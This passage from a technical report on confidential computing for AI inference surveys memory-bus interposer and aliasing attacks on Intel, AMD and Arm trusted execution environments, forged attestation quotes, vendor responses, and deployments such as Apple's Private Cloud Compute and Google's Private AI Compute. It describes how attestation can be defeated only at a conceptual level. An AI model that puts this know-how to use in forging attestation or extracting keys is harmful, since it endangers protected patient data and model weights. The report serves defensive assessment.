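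AMD said in April 2026 that no action was necessary because the attack depends on a vulnerability it had already disclosed. This is unconvincing because AMD's remedy for that 2021 flaw let customers use attestation to detect machines with old firmware, and a stolen seed makes the attestation worthless. The flawed boot code is also permanent. A cautious data owner can refuse all reports from Milan processors, which is easy to enforce because each AMD generation has its own root certificate.

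*DisARMed* (Henes, Bowden and colleagues, 2026) extends memory aliasing attacks to Arm chips. It compromised TrustZone, an older Arm TEE, from a program that did not control the operating system. The paper's summary does not mention Arm's newer CCA.

### The vendors' replies

Intel (2025) considers WireTap and Battering RAM outside the scope of its protection and declined to list them as vulnerabilities. It says its memory encryption gives limited confidentiality against physical attackers and no protection against changes or replay. Intel takes the same position in *TEE.fail* (2025), which names fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon and Xeon 6 as the platforms to which the researchers extended their work. In *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025), AMD also plans no mitigation, because SEV-SNP's threat model excludes physical attacks. In *SEV-SNP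 Physical Memory Aliasing*, AMD gave the same reason for not acting on Battering RAM.

NVIDIA argues that the H100 resists physical attacks because memory inside a sealed package is hard to reach. That argument doesn't cover the CPU's memory modules, which TEE.fail exploited.

Intel's exclusion of physical attacks was less clear when it introduced TDX. In a 2021 white paper, Intel wrote that TDX helps defend against limited physical attacks, including capturing memory contents, but not against replay. WireTap and TEE.fail capture memory contents and don't need to replay them.

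Whether the exclusion is acceptable depends on whom the hospital fears. TEEs remain valuable against a remote intruder, or a dishonest administrator without access to the server hall, who may control the hypervisor but can't fit an interposer. If the hospital fears the cloud company itself, the exclusion removes much of the protection it wanted, because the company controls the building. Chuang and colleagues found the same gap in practice, where manufacturers rely on the operator for physical security even though many applications use TEEs to avoid trusting the operator.

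Good physical security at the hospital's chosen data centre doesn't prevent a diversion attack either if the verifier accepts any genuine chip. The WireTap researchers therefore advised networks not to let arbitrary participants join as trusted machines.

An attack does more damage when many machines share one secret. Every validating machine in the Secret network held the same master key, so Chuang and colleagues could obtain it by attacking a single one. A developer who gives a hundred machines the same weights faces a similar risk, because a successful attack on any one of them can expose the model.

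### What updates and revocation can repair

Updates can fix firmware flaws and add checks, as AMD's did after BadRAM. Intel recommends an integrity mode, available on fifth-generation Xeons and some Xeon 6 processors, as additional protection against aliasing attacks such as Battering RAM. This mode detects altered memory, so it probably won't stop an attacker who only reads memory.

Preventing WireTap and TEE.fail requires encryption that produces a new ciphertext on every write. Intel told Chuang and colleagues that a microcode update can't change the encryption engine, so new processors would need a different one. Their designers would have to find a way to protect a terabyte of memory without slowing it too much. Placing the memory in the processor's package would also make it harder to reach, but would limit its size. Shen and Qin propose write protection for the fuses in Milan processors,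 and this also has to be built into the chip.

Even when an update can fix a flaw, verifiers may be slow to require it. In a process called Trusted Computing Base Recovery, Intel publishes new verification data under which unpatched machines no longer count as up to date. But according to Intel's *Platform Security Guidance*, verifiers receive this data by default only 12 months after the flaw becomes public. Intel disclosed a group of TDX flaws on February 10, 2026, and the new data becomes the default on February 10, 2027. A verifier with default settings can therefore still accept a machine without those fixes in December 2026. The hospital can avoid this delay by choosing the "early" setting.

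Recovery also replaces the PCK certificate, which helps if an attacker stole the old key through a flaw that the update fixes. It helps much less against TEE.fail, because the attacker can repeat the extraction on the updated machine.

Revoking a machine's certificate makes its stolen key useless against verifiers that check for revocation. But someone has to discover the theft first, and a forged report looks the same as a real one.

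Attackers could even extract a key before the cloud company buys the processor. In *How to recover trust in Intel TDX platform*, a question on Intel's forum, Elod raised the case of a second-hand chip whose key someone had extracted months or years earlier, and asked whether Intel had a recovery procedure that customers could combine with an inspection and a locked enclosure. The question had received no replies by November 2025.

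### Vouching for a machine's owner and location

Until new memory hardware arrives, a data owner can choose to accept reports only from machines that a trusted organisation says it controls. The simplest method is to keep a list of approved chip identifiers. If an attacker forged a report using a key stolen from their own server, the data owner would reject it, because the certificate chain ties that key to an identifier that is not on the list.

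*TEE Anchor* puts the identifier in a certificate signed by the organisation that owns the machine. The verifier checks the normal attestation report first and then compares the two identifiers, which added about five milliseconds in tests on Intel systems. The organisation can revoke the certificate as soon as it sells a machine or suspects an attack, without waiting for the chip maker.

Intel has a similar scheme for SGX and TDX, called Platform Ownership Endorsements. The draft *A CoRIM Profile for Intel Platform Ownership Endorsements (POE)* (Bronk, Zmijewski and Beaney, 2026) has no built-in revocation channel and relies on expiry dates to limit how long stale endorsements stay valid. Intel's tool sets a default lifetime of five years, so a server sold after one year could carry its former owner's endorsement for another four. The draft recommends shorter periods. On AMD processors,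 the VLEK also identifies the cloud provider.

Other designs add evidence from outside the processor. *Proof of Cloud* links the confidential virtual machine to a TPM that the data centre's operator has certified. Flashbots, which helped design it, says this combines two roots of trust, the chip maker's and the operator's. According to *TEE Anchor*, obtaining the TPM's evidence takes 300 to 550 milliseconds, and the TPM may add weaknesses of its own. The separate Proof of Cloud Alliance keeps a public registry of chips and their locations. Its members may inspect a machine in person or attach tamper-evident radio tags, and they vote on additions to the registry.

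These schemes work well against an outsider with a server on a workbench. They are weaker against a dishonest cloud company, which can endorse a machine and then attach an interposer to it. Independent inspectors make this harder, but an inspection shows only where the machine was that day. For its most sensitive work, the hospital would also want locked racks, seals, cameras and a record of every repair, with someone outside the cloud company checking them.

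Endorsement also fails if someone stole the key before the organisation registered the machine, since a report forged with it would carry an approved identifier. *TEE Anchor* leaves this case to purchasing controls and suggests that the organisation reset the platform's keys when installing the machine, if the hardware allows it.

### Trust in the manufacturer

A chip maker can undermine attestation without physical access to a server because it controls the root certificate. It could create a new key, certify that the key belongs to a real processor, and use it to sign any report. An intruder who took over the company's certificate system could do the same, and a government might order the company to do it, perhaps in secret.

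Manufacturers hold other sensitive keys too. For servers with several processors, Intel offers one registration method that stores the platform's root keys and another that discards them after deriving the PCK. A field in the PCK certificate shows which method was used, so a data owner can refuse platforms whose keys were stored. Discarding the keys reduces what a thief could take from Intel's database, but the data owner still has to trust that Intel deleted them.

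Honest mistakes by the manufacturer are the better documented danger. AMD left the fuses on its Milan chips writable, and Unmitigated Risk attributes the microcode flaw that Google found to an insecure hash in AMD's signature check. Shen and Qin point out that AMD does not document how its chips protect the root seed, so outsiders had to reverse-engineer the mechanism before they could find the error. After AMD published part of its security processor's firmware in 2023, a researcher found several more flaws. Publishing more of these designs would let outsiders find such errors sooner.

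Using chips from two manufacturers doesn't necessarily divide the trust between them. In the TEE.fail demonstration, a genuine NVIDIA attestation did not expose the forged Intel quote. An endorsement from the cloud company doesn't solve the problem either, because a manufacturer could put an endorsed machine's identifier in a false certificate. The hospital might notice that the machine's public key had changed, but ordinary firmware updates also change those keys.

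## What can be deployed today, and what has to wait

A hospital that wants to use a confidential model in December 2026 can subscribe to a finished service or rent suitable machines and set one up itself. A finished service saves the hospital most of the work of checking reports and releasing keys. But outsiders can inspect some services much more closely than others, and the two with the most public documentation serve only their makers' own devices.

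### Apple's Private Cloud Compute

Apple launched Private Cloud Compute in 2024 for AI requests too demanding for a phone or laptop. It ran only on Apple's chips in Apple's data centres until June 2026, when Apple extended it to Google Cloud. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* lists the new hardware as Intel processors with TDX, NVIDIA GPUs in confidential mode and Google's Titan security chip. NVIDIA identifies the GPUs as Blackwell.

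Apple uses Google's machines to run AFM 3 Cloud Pro, its most capable model, which handles complex reasoning and tasks that use other software. Its other cloud models run on Apple chips. Apple has not published the number of weights in any of these models, so the service is not evidence that a model too large for eight GPUs can run this way.

Most confidential virtual machines treat the host's software as hostile and leave it out of the trusted computing base, but Apple includes it. Phones and laptops check the host's firmware and operating system as well as the software in the virtual machine, and no administrator may have special access to either while they run. One reason Apple gives is that a TEE doesn't reliably stop a hostile host from observing side channels such as timing. An attacker can't run a program to observe them on a host that runs only known software. Patil and Lagar-Cavilla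 (2026), in *Powering the next era of Confidential AI*, add that Google and Apple built an open-source host system so that outsiders could inspect it.

Apple also keeps a tamper-evident ledger of all the Google hardware in the service. Apple requires attestation from at least two roots of trust, made by independent vendors, for any component that could leak user data if compromised. In the TEE.fail demonstration, one stolen Intel key was enough to make a computer with no TEE look genuine. Under Apple's rule, a forger should also need a valid signature from another vendor's chip.

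InfoQ's *Apple Extends Private Cloud Compute to Google Cloud for the First Time* (2026) concludes that compromising a single vendor is not enough to break the verification. That is plausible for forged reports, but a GPU has to work on readable data, so a flaw in the GPU could expose a prompt without any forgery. The ledger can show that a machine belongs to the service, but not whether someone in the building has attached an interposer to its memory.

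Two smaller design choices address attacks from earlier in the chain. A separate process reads the incoming network data for each request, so a bug there doesn't immediately expose the model server. Apple also keeps the attested keys in a separate confidential virtual machine, away from outside input, which makes it harder to steal the private key needed for a relay attack.

Apple publishes the Private Cloud Compute software for inspection and gives researchers access to live machines through its bounty programme. Sentry's *Beyond Prompt Injection* (2026) reports that a researcher received $150,000 for finding a flaw in the service, which shows that outsiders do inspect it and that attested software can still have serious bugs. Apple's *SOC 3* (2026) covers an Ernst & Young examination of the controls for setting up the service's machines, but the examination period ended in April 2026, before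 Apple announced the move to Google.

Several questions about the Google machines remained open over the summer. Apple said it would phase in the full set of protections during a preview period and update its security guide later in the year. InfoQ noted that the companies had not disclosed the regions or capacity involved. It also quoted systems architect Jonathan Sandhu, who asked what would happen if a government made a demand of Google that it would not make of Apple. Apple's design offers partial protection, because Apple's devices reject software that Apple has not approved, no matter who orders Google to install it, but Google would still have physical possession of the machines.

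Converge Digest's *Apple Extends Private Cloud Compute Beyond Apple Data Centers* (2026) describes a four-level scale for cloud AI proposed by Ivan Krstić, Apple's head of security engineering. Level 0 relies on the company's policies. Level 1 adds a sealed environment with measured boot. Level 2 lets outsiders verify the software and prevents the operator from singling out a user, and Level 3 adds defences against side channels and tampered hardware. Apple designed the scale to suit its own product, but the distinction between Levels 1 and 2 is also useful when assessing other services.

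### Google's Private AI Compute

Google's Private AI Compute also gives phones access to a larger model in the cloud. It runs the model on tensor processing units (TPUs), Google's own AI chips. NCC Group, a security firm, reviewed the system for Google between April and September 2025. According to its *Public Report* (2025), ten consultants spent 100 person-days on the work: 21 on the overall design, 64 on selected components and 15 on writing the public summary.

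*Private AI Compute in the Cloud* (Anderson, Bakos Lang and colleagues, 2025) traces a request through Google's system. The phone opens an encrypted session with a front-end server, which passes the request to a second server that chooses a TPU. A third server filters the answer. All three servers run in TEEs on ordinary processors, while the TPUs are part of what Google calls a hardened platform.

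The phone relies on Google to check that the front-end server is genuine. It encrypts its data to a fixed public key, and a Google service called Keystore holds the private key. Keystore decrypts data only for a server with a valid token from Borg Prime, Google's central system for managing computing jobs. Borg Prime issues the token after checking the server's hardware attestation report.

Google could therefore make Borg Prime issue a token to an altered server that copies every request. Anderson and colleagues accept this as unavoidable, because Google also designs the TPUs and could build a leak into the chip. Their argument holds for hardware, but it excuses the software risk too easily. Adding a secret channel to a chip takes years and leaves physical evidence in every copy, while issuing a false token takes one decision. A phone could also detect the altered program by verifying the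 server's report against a public log.

#### What the reviewers left out and what they found

The review excluded the AMD SEV-SNP platform that the servers' TEEs depend on, the phone apps that use the service, and the implementation of the protocol that encrypts traffic between Google's servers. The consultants checked how Google used these parts, but not whether the parts were sound.

They reported 11 findings, three of medium risk and none higher. Several concerned attestation:

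- An attacker could exhaust a program's memory by sending it unlimited attestation data before the handshake. (Medium risk.)
- The session protocol did not verify a complete record of the messages exchanged, which might allow various attacks. The consultants rated the risk low but had not determined whether anyone could exploit it.
- The code that checks the certificates of Android phones was fragile and possibly insecure. (Low risk.)

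The consultants also noted that the function that ties attestation to the session reported success if no attestation had succeeded, because it had nothing to check. They did not count this as a vulnerability, since it should not happen in normal use, but they advised Google to make the function fail in that case. Google said it was working on the findings.

The limits on outside verification matter more than these bugs. Google publishes hashes of the approved programs in a ledger, but when the consultants tried the audit procedure, they needed access to Google's internal systems, so only Google and auditors it admits could do the check. The instructions also did not explain how to recognise the correct signing keys, so an auditor who followed them could have accepted a malicious key.

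Some of the evidence came from Google. To show that a crashing program would not save its memory to disk, Google's staff crashed three programs while the consultants watched over a shared screen. The consultants also looked through more than 370 internal services the programs could contact and found few obvious privacy problems, but they had little background on each service. Google acknowledges that a malicious program could ignore the rules on which services it may contact.

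#### Hiding who is asking

Google tries to separate each request from the person who sent it, so that an insider who breaks into one server can't look for a particular user. The phone proves to one Google server that it is genuine. That server uses a blind signature to sign a token without seeing the token's final form. The phone then presents the token to a relay run by Cloudflare or Fastly, which hides the phone's network address from the model's servers.

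Google and the relay company could undo this by working together. Timing can also reveal a user's identity, for example if only one person is using the service at the time, or if someone regularly uploads unusually large documents. Google replied that the number of users makes such matching difficult. The encrypted messages have no padding, so an observer can also see roughly how long each question and answer is.

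Anderson and colleagues conclude that the system gives strong protection against a rogue insider at Google, but not against Google as an organisation. Google said it planned to let experts inspect the attestation evidence and more of the software. In June 2026, *OpenPcc* (2026), a paper on an open alternative, still described the system as closed-source, with no program files for outsiders to inspect.

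### Services for other customers

Meta's Private Processing serves WhatsApp users. Trail of Bits reviewed it but missed its vulnerability to relay attacks, which shows that an outside review does not substitute for a sound protocol.

None of these three services would let the hospital run a model under its own contract and policy. Cohere, a Canadian AI company, comes closer with Model Vault, which gives each customer a dedicated deployment of a Cohere model. On September 16, 2026, Cohere added an encrypted tier at no extra charge. According to Kerner (2026), *Cohere's Model Vault now encrypts AI inference*, the tier uses a confidential virtual machine on TDX or SEV-SNP and NVIDIA GPUs in confidential mode. Cohere says neither it nor the cloud company can read the prompts.

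Cohere registers reference values for its software with Intel's verification service, which confirms at start-up that the machine matches them. A match doesn't show that the software keeps prompts out of its logs. Cohere plans to publish the serving software so that auditors can check this, but until then the hospital has to trust Cohere.

Cohere says every answer comes with an attestation report, but Kerner could not establish whether verification happens for each request or only when the machine starts. A report that arrives with the answer cannot protect the question, which has already been sent, so the hospital should insist on verifying a report tied to its own connection before it sends any records.

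| Service | Who can use it | Hardware | Who can check the software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private Cloud Compute, original | Users of Apple devices | Apple chips | Anyone, from published software and a public log |
| Private Cloud Compute on Google Cloud | Users of Apple devices | Intel TDX, NVIDIA Blackwell, Google Titan | Anyone, under the same rules, with the host software included |
| Private AI Compute | Users of Google's Pixel phones | AMD SEV-SNP and Google TPUs | Google and auditors it admits, as of late 2025 |
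| Model Vault, encrypted tier | Cohere's business customers | Intel TDX or AMD SEV-SNP, with NVIDIA GPUs | Customers can match hashes, but Cohere has only promised to publish the serving software |

#### Renting the parts

If the hospital wants to choose its own model, it can rent the hardware. *Verifiable, private AI* (Lugani and Narjala, 2026) describes Google Cloud's Confidential G4 machines, which were in preview in June 2026 and use NVIDIA's RTX PRO 6000 Blackwell GPUs and AMD processors. Google offers them in every region that has ordinary G4 machines, which helps a hospital whose records must stay in one country. The announcement names only AMD's SEV family, so the hospital should confirm that its virtual machine uses SEV-SNP, which has the page checks that the original SEV lacked.

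Google also offers Confidential Space, where several parties can combine secret data without revealing it to each other or to Google. This suits the hospital and the model's developer, who each need to keep data from the other. Confidential Space's support for Hopper GPUs is now generally available. Customers can have Intel's service verify the environment before they release keys, so they don't have to rely on Google to judge its own machines.

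Google has published software that uses attested TLS to encrypt prompts on the hospital's computer and decrypt them only inside the TEE. Before relying on it, the hospital should check whether the attestation report is bound to the connection's keys, since Sardar and colleagues found several products that failed on this point.

### Accelerators from other companies

The confidential GPUs the hospital can rent from Google are made by NVIDIA, but the largest AI developers also use other companies' chips. In late 2025, Anthropic was using Amazon's Trainium chips and Google's TPUs alongside NVIDIA's GPUs, and OpenAI had signed deals for chips from AMD and Broadcom. elsiejang1 points out that a model's weights are only as secure as the least secure chip or data centre that holds them.

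In a survey from early 2026, elsiejang1 found that only NVIDIA appeared to offer confidential computing on the accelerator itself. The survey emphasises that Google's and Amazon's chips lack memory encryption, but that alone is a poor test, because NVIDIA's H100 does not encrypt its own memory either. A data owner needs an accelerator that blocks the host from accessing its memory, decrypts incoming data itself and signs a report of its own state.

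**Google TPU.** Google says its Titanium security architecture reached TPUs with the sixth generation. The seventh has a built-in root of trust, secure boot and protection for its testing and debugging functions, according to elsiejang1. These features make it difficult for an intruder to load altered firmware or attach a debugger. They do not encrypt memory or, by themselves, give a customer a report to verify.

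At an October 2025 workshop, a Google representative told elsiejang1 that TPUs did not yet support confidential computing and that more demand might lead the company to plan for it. Lugani and Narjala listed no confidential TPU the following June. However, TechRadar has described a first confidential TPU, which Google paired with AMD processors. Google therefore seems to be adding the missing support, but a TEE on the AMD processor provides little evidence about the TPU next to it. A developer should ask whether the TPU signs its own report before treating the pair as equivalent to an NVIDIA system.

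**AWS Trainium.** Amazon's Nitro System, the hardware and software that isolates virtual machines in its cloud, is meant to prevent Amazon's own operators from accessing them. Amazon promises this in its service terms, and a third party has reviewed the design. Amazon can also verify the software on a machine before releasing the key to a model's weights. But its Nitro Enclaves have historically run only on the main processor, and elsiejang1 found no equivalent of NVIDIA's confidential mode on Trainium. Amazon designs the isolation, makes the accelerator and runs the data center, so a customer who distrusts Amazon has no independent root of trust.

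AMD can bring its Instinct GPUs into an SEV-SNP virtual machine through SEV-TIO, its version of the TDISP approach. The connection between processor and GPU is encrypted, and the virtual machine can check the GPU's identity. elsiejang1 reports that the GPU has no secure enclave of its own, so the protection depends on the processor's TEE and that connection.

### Workarounds for chips without a confidential mode

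Cloud companies already own many accelerators that will never have a confidential mode. Three methods aim to use them anyway, each with a different tradeoff.

#### Letting only the TEE reach the accelerator

Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) describes a bridge between a processor's TEE and an ordinary accelerator. The weights and prompts stay encrypted until they reach the TEE, which decrypts them and passes them to the accelerator. The processor or hypervisor blocks every other program from using the accelerator. For example, the hardware could let only certain processor cores access the accelerator, or set aside a region of accelerator memory that software can write to but not read.

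Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that this method is "not airtight". The data crosses to the accelerator unencrypted, so someone who taps the connection can read it. The accelerator also has to isolate its memory and turn off its debugging functions, which an older chip may not be able to do. If the hypervisor enforces the rule, the data owner has to trust the hypervisor again. AMD's SEV-TIO is stronger than this method because it avoids the unencrypted connection, although elsiejang1 groups the two together.

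The paper treats the accelerator as a single device and does not cover links between accelerators. A developer who splits a model over many chips would have to secure those links separately.

#### Checking the results of an untrusted GPU

A TEE can also give work to an untrusted GPU and check the answers. This is practical because checking a matrix multiplication takes much less work than doing one. Suppose the GPU claims that A × B = C. The TEE picks a secret random list of numbers, w, and tests whether:

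A(Bw) = Cw

Take a small case:

- A has rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and B has rows (2, 0) and (1, 2).
- The correct C has rows (4, 4) and (10, 8).
- With w = (1, 2), Bw is (2, 5), so A(Bw) is (12, 26). Cw is also (12, 26), and the TEE accepts the answer.
- If the GPU changes the first row of C to (4, 5), Cw becomes (14, 26), and the TEE rejects it.

The GPU has no access to w, so it can't produce an error designed to cancel out. For 8,192 × 8,192 matrices, this check needs about 2,700 times fewer multiplications than the full calculation.

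Chen, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Communication-Efficient Verifiable Attention for LLM Inference*, adapted the idea to language models in a system called VeriAttn. GPUs round their results, so an honest answer can differ slightly from the exact one. VeriAttn therefore accepts differences below a limit measured on honest GPUs, which leaves a dishonest GPU room for very small changes. Attention layers also calculate exponentials, y = e^s, which the matrix test cannot check. For these, the TEE picks secret whole numbers a₁, a₂ and so on, and tests whether:

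log(y₁^a₁ × y₂^a₂ × …) = a₁s₁ + a₂s₂ + …

The researchers tested models with 3 to 14 billion weights on a TDX virtual machine with an NVIDIA H20. With a 6,000-token prompt, VeriAttn produced the first token 2.6 to 3.4 times as fast as an earlier method of checking GPU results, and 3.1 to 5.2 times as fast as running the whole model in the TEE. A method based on cryptographic proofs took around a hundred times as long as VeriAttn. None of the comparisons included an ordinary GPU without checks, so they don't measure how much speed a customer would lose.

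VeriAttn protects integrity only. The GPU sees the prompts and the weights, so the method would tell the hospital that nobody had altered a diagnosis but would not keep the diagnosis secret. Earlier systems of this kind tried to hide the data too. In a simple version, the TEE adds random numbers r to its data x, sends the sum to the GPU, and later removes their effect:

W(x + r) − Wr = Wx

Masking hides x from the GPU, but the GPU still needs the weights W, so masking doesn't protect the developer's weights. The TEE also has to remove the mask before every step that isn't a simple multiplication. Chen and colleagues note that moving the protected data back and forth slows such systems, and that the systems' designs did not account for this.

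#### Calculating on data that stays hidden

Homomorphic encryption would remove the need to trust the accelerator with readable data, but it is far too slow for large models. Multi-party computation, another cryptographic method, divides the work among several independent companies so that none of them sees the real data. An attacker would have to compromise all or most of them.

Anderson and colleagues judge both methods infeasible for AI in the foreseeable future. They note that the methods can now handle simple tasks such as producing a digital signature, but running a modern model takes millions to billions of times more computation. Chrapek and colleagues also found multi-party computation impractical for language models. *OpenPcc* mentions a 2026 system that combines multi-party computation with deliberately added noise, but its users have to fine-tune the model first.

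The bridge is therefore the only one of these methods that could serve a large confidential model soon, but it does not protect against someone who can tap the server's connections.

### The case for waiting

The strictest published requirements concern the weights of the most capable models. *Securing AI Model Weights*, published by the research institute RAND in May 2024, defines five security levels. Level 4 is meant to withstand attacks by leading cyber-capable institutions, and Level 5 attacks by the most capable states. RAND recommends these two levels for frontier models. Its experts overwhelmingly agreed that confidential computing is valuable, although RAND called the technology nascent on GPUs.

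elsiejang1 and Pattern Labs and Anthropic both set out what RAND requires of a TEE at Level 4. It has to protect against physical attacks. The key that encrypts the weights has to originate in the TEE and never leave it. The TEE may run only code that someone has specified, audited and signed in advance, and the code may output only the model's response.

Current products do not meet the physical requirement. RAND noted that the H100 lacked this protection, and WireTap and TEE.fail have since shown that server processors lack it too.

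The key requirement rules out the arrangement in which the developer keeps the key to the weights on its own premises and releases it after a successful check. Pattern Labs and Anthropic compare three places for the key service:

- The cloud company's own key service is the most convenient. But an intruder who takes over the developer's administrator account could change the service's policy and decrypt the weights.
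- A server that the developer runs avoids that danger. The developer then has to build the service securely, protect its connection over an outside network, and get the verification of reports right.
- A key service inside the TEE meets RAND's requirement. It is difficult to build, because some confidential virtual machines have no private storage that survives a restart. The service may have to run without interruption and keep the key in encrypted memory.

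Developers can meet the requirement for audited code now by using measurements and reproducible builds, if they are willing to show auditors the program that serves the model.

The major AI companies have supported these goals for some time. In May 2024, OpenAI called for extending trusted computing from the main processor to AI accelerators. That month, Google DeepMind's first Frontier Safety Framework listed TPUs with confidential computing as part of its highest security level. Google had still not produced such a chip 17 months later, judging by its representative's remark at the workshop. Anthropic's *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines* names weight security as one of two main reasons to adopt the technology. But *OpenPcc* notes that Anthropic's paper with Pattern Labs is a high-level design, not a system that others can deploy.

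Workload size is a separate reason to wait, at least until customers can turn on full-rack protection for Vera Rubin and avoid the slow path between servers. Protecting the full rack won't automatically make it resistant to an interposer.

A different accelerator design could reduce the dependence on the main processor. Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe a design in which only the accelerator can decrypt the prompts and weights, and the main processor just forwards ciphertext. An attack on the processor's memory would then reveal neither the prompts nor the weights. The H100 doesn't work this way, because the driver has to handle the data in a confidential virtual machine before the GPU receives it.

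### The case for starting now

Waiting for new hardware is safe only if the secret is protected in the meantime. Many data owners already send private text to ordinary cloud machines, and many developers keep readable weights on them. For both groups, a TEE with known weaknesses is still a clear improvement, because it protects against remote intruders and most of the cloud company's administrators.

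A model that fits on eight GPUs usually loses little speed in confidential mode if the developer uses serving software adapted to that mode. Much of the preparation, such as making builds reproducible and writing a policy for releasing keys, will carry over to newer chips, though the developer will have to change the reference values.

perfectforward, in *Private AI clouds are the future of inference*, adds that one boundary can protect both the users' questions and the developer's weights, so that a thief would have to break the same defences to get either. This gives the developer a reason of its own to pay for its users' privacy. It also means that a single successful attack could expose both.

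The argument is weaker for an owner who would otherwise keep the secret out of the cloud. If attestation leads the hospital to upload records that it would have kept in its own building, more people could attack them.

#### The hospital

If the hospital already uses an ordinary cloud model for its summaries, it should move to a trusted execution environment now. It can choose a model that fits on one eight-GPU server. Confidential Space or a similar service would keep the developer's software from sending records elsewhere, if the approved build and network rules forbid it.

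The hospital should run the verifier itself or use one that the cloud company does not control, and accept reports only from machines that a named organisation has endorsed. It should also test the model on its own long records before signing a contract, because writing short summaries of long documents was among the slower workloads.

A foreign intelligence service could plausibly recruit someone with access to the server hall to get a head of government's medical file. Until processors resist physical attacks, the hospital can process the few files this sensitive with a smaller model on a machine in its own building, or leave them to human staff.

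#### A developer with a multi-trillion-weight model

Suppose the developer's model has three trillion weights at 4 bits each, or 1,500 GB. That is slightly too large for eight B200s, which have 1,464 GB of memory, but eight B300s would hold it and leave 804 GB for conversations. This developer can use confidential mode today, and leaving it off would give a remote intruder an easier route to the weights.

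A model with ten trillion weights needs either several B300 servers connected in a pipeline or a Grace Blackwell rack rented as bare metal. The rack is acceptable for protecting the weights from the cloud company but would not satisfy a hospital that also wants to hide its records from the developer.

Neither arrangement meets RAND's Level 4, so the developer still needs guarded buildings that few people may enter. This matters most abroad. US policy since July 2025 has encouraged companies to export complete AI systems, including data centres in partner countries, where local staff may come under pressure from their government. An attestation report from such a site cannot show that someone has opened the server. With current hardware, the developer would do better to run its most capable model only at sites it can physically secure and send a smaller one overseas.

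The developer faces a similar choice within its own mixed fleet. It can restrict the most valuable weights to chips with a confidential mode, but then its TPUs and Trainium chips can't run those models when demand rises. elsiejang1 expects this restriction to become harder to maintain as developers add more kinds of hardware. One way to enforce it is to have the key broker refuse any machine whose accelerator can't sign an attestation report, so that an engineer short of capacity can't quietly make an exception.
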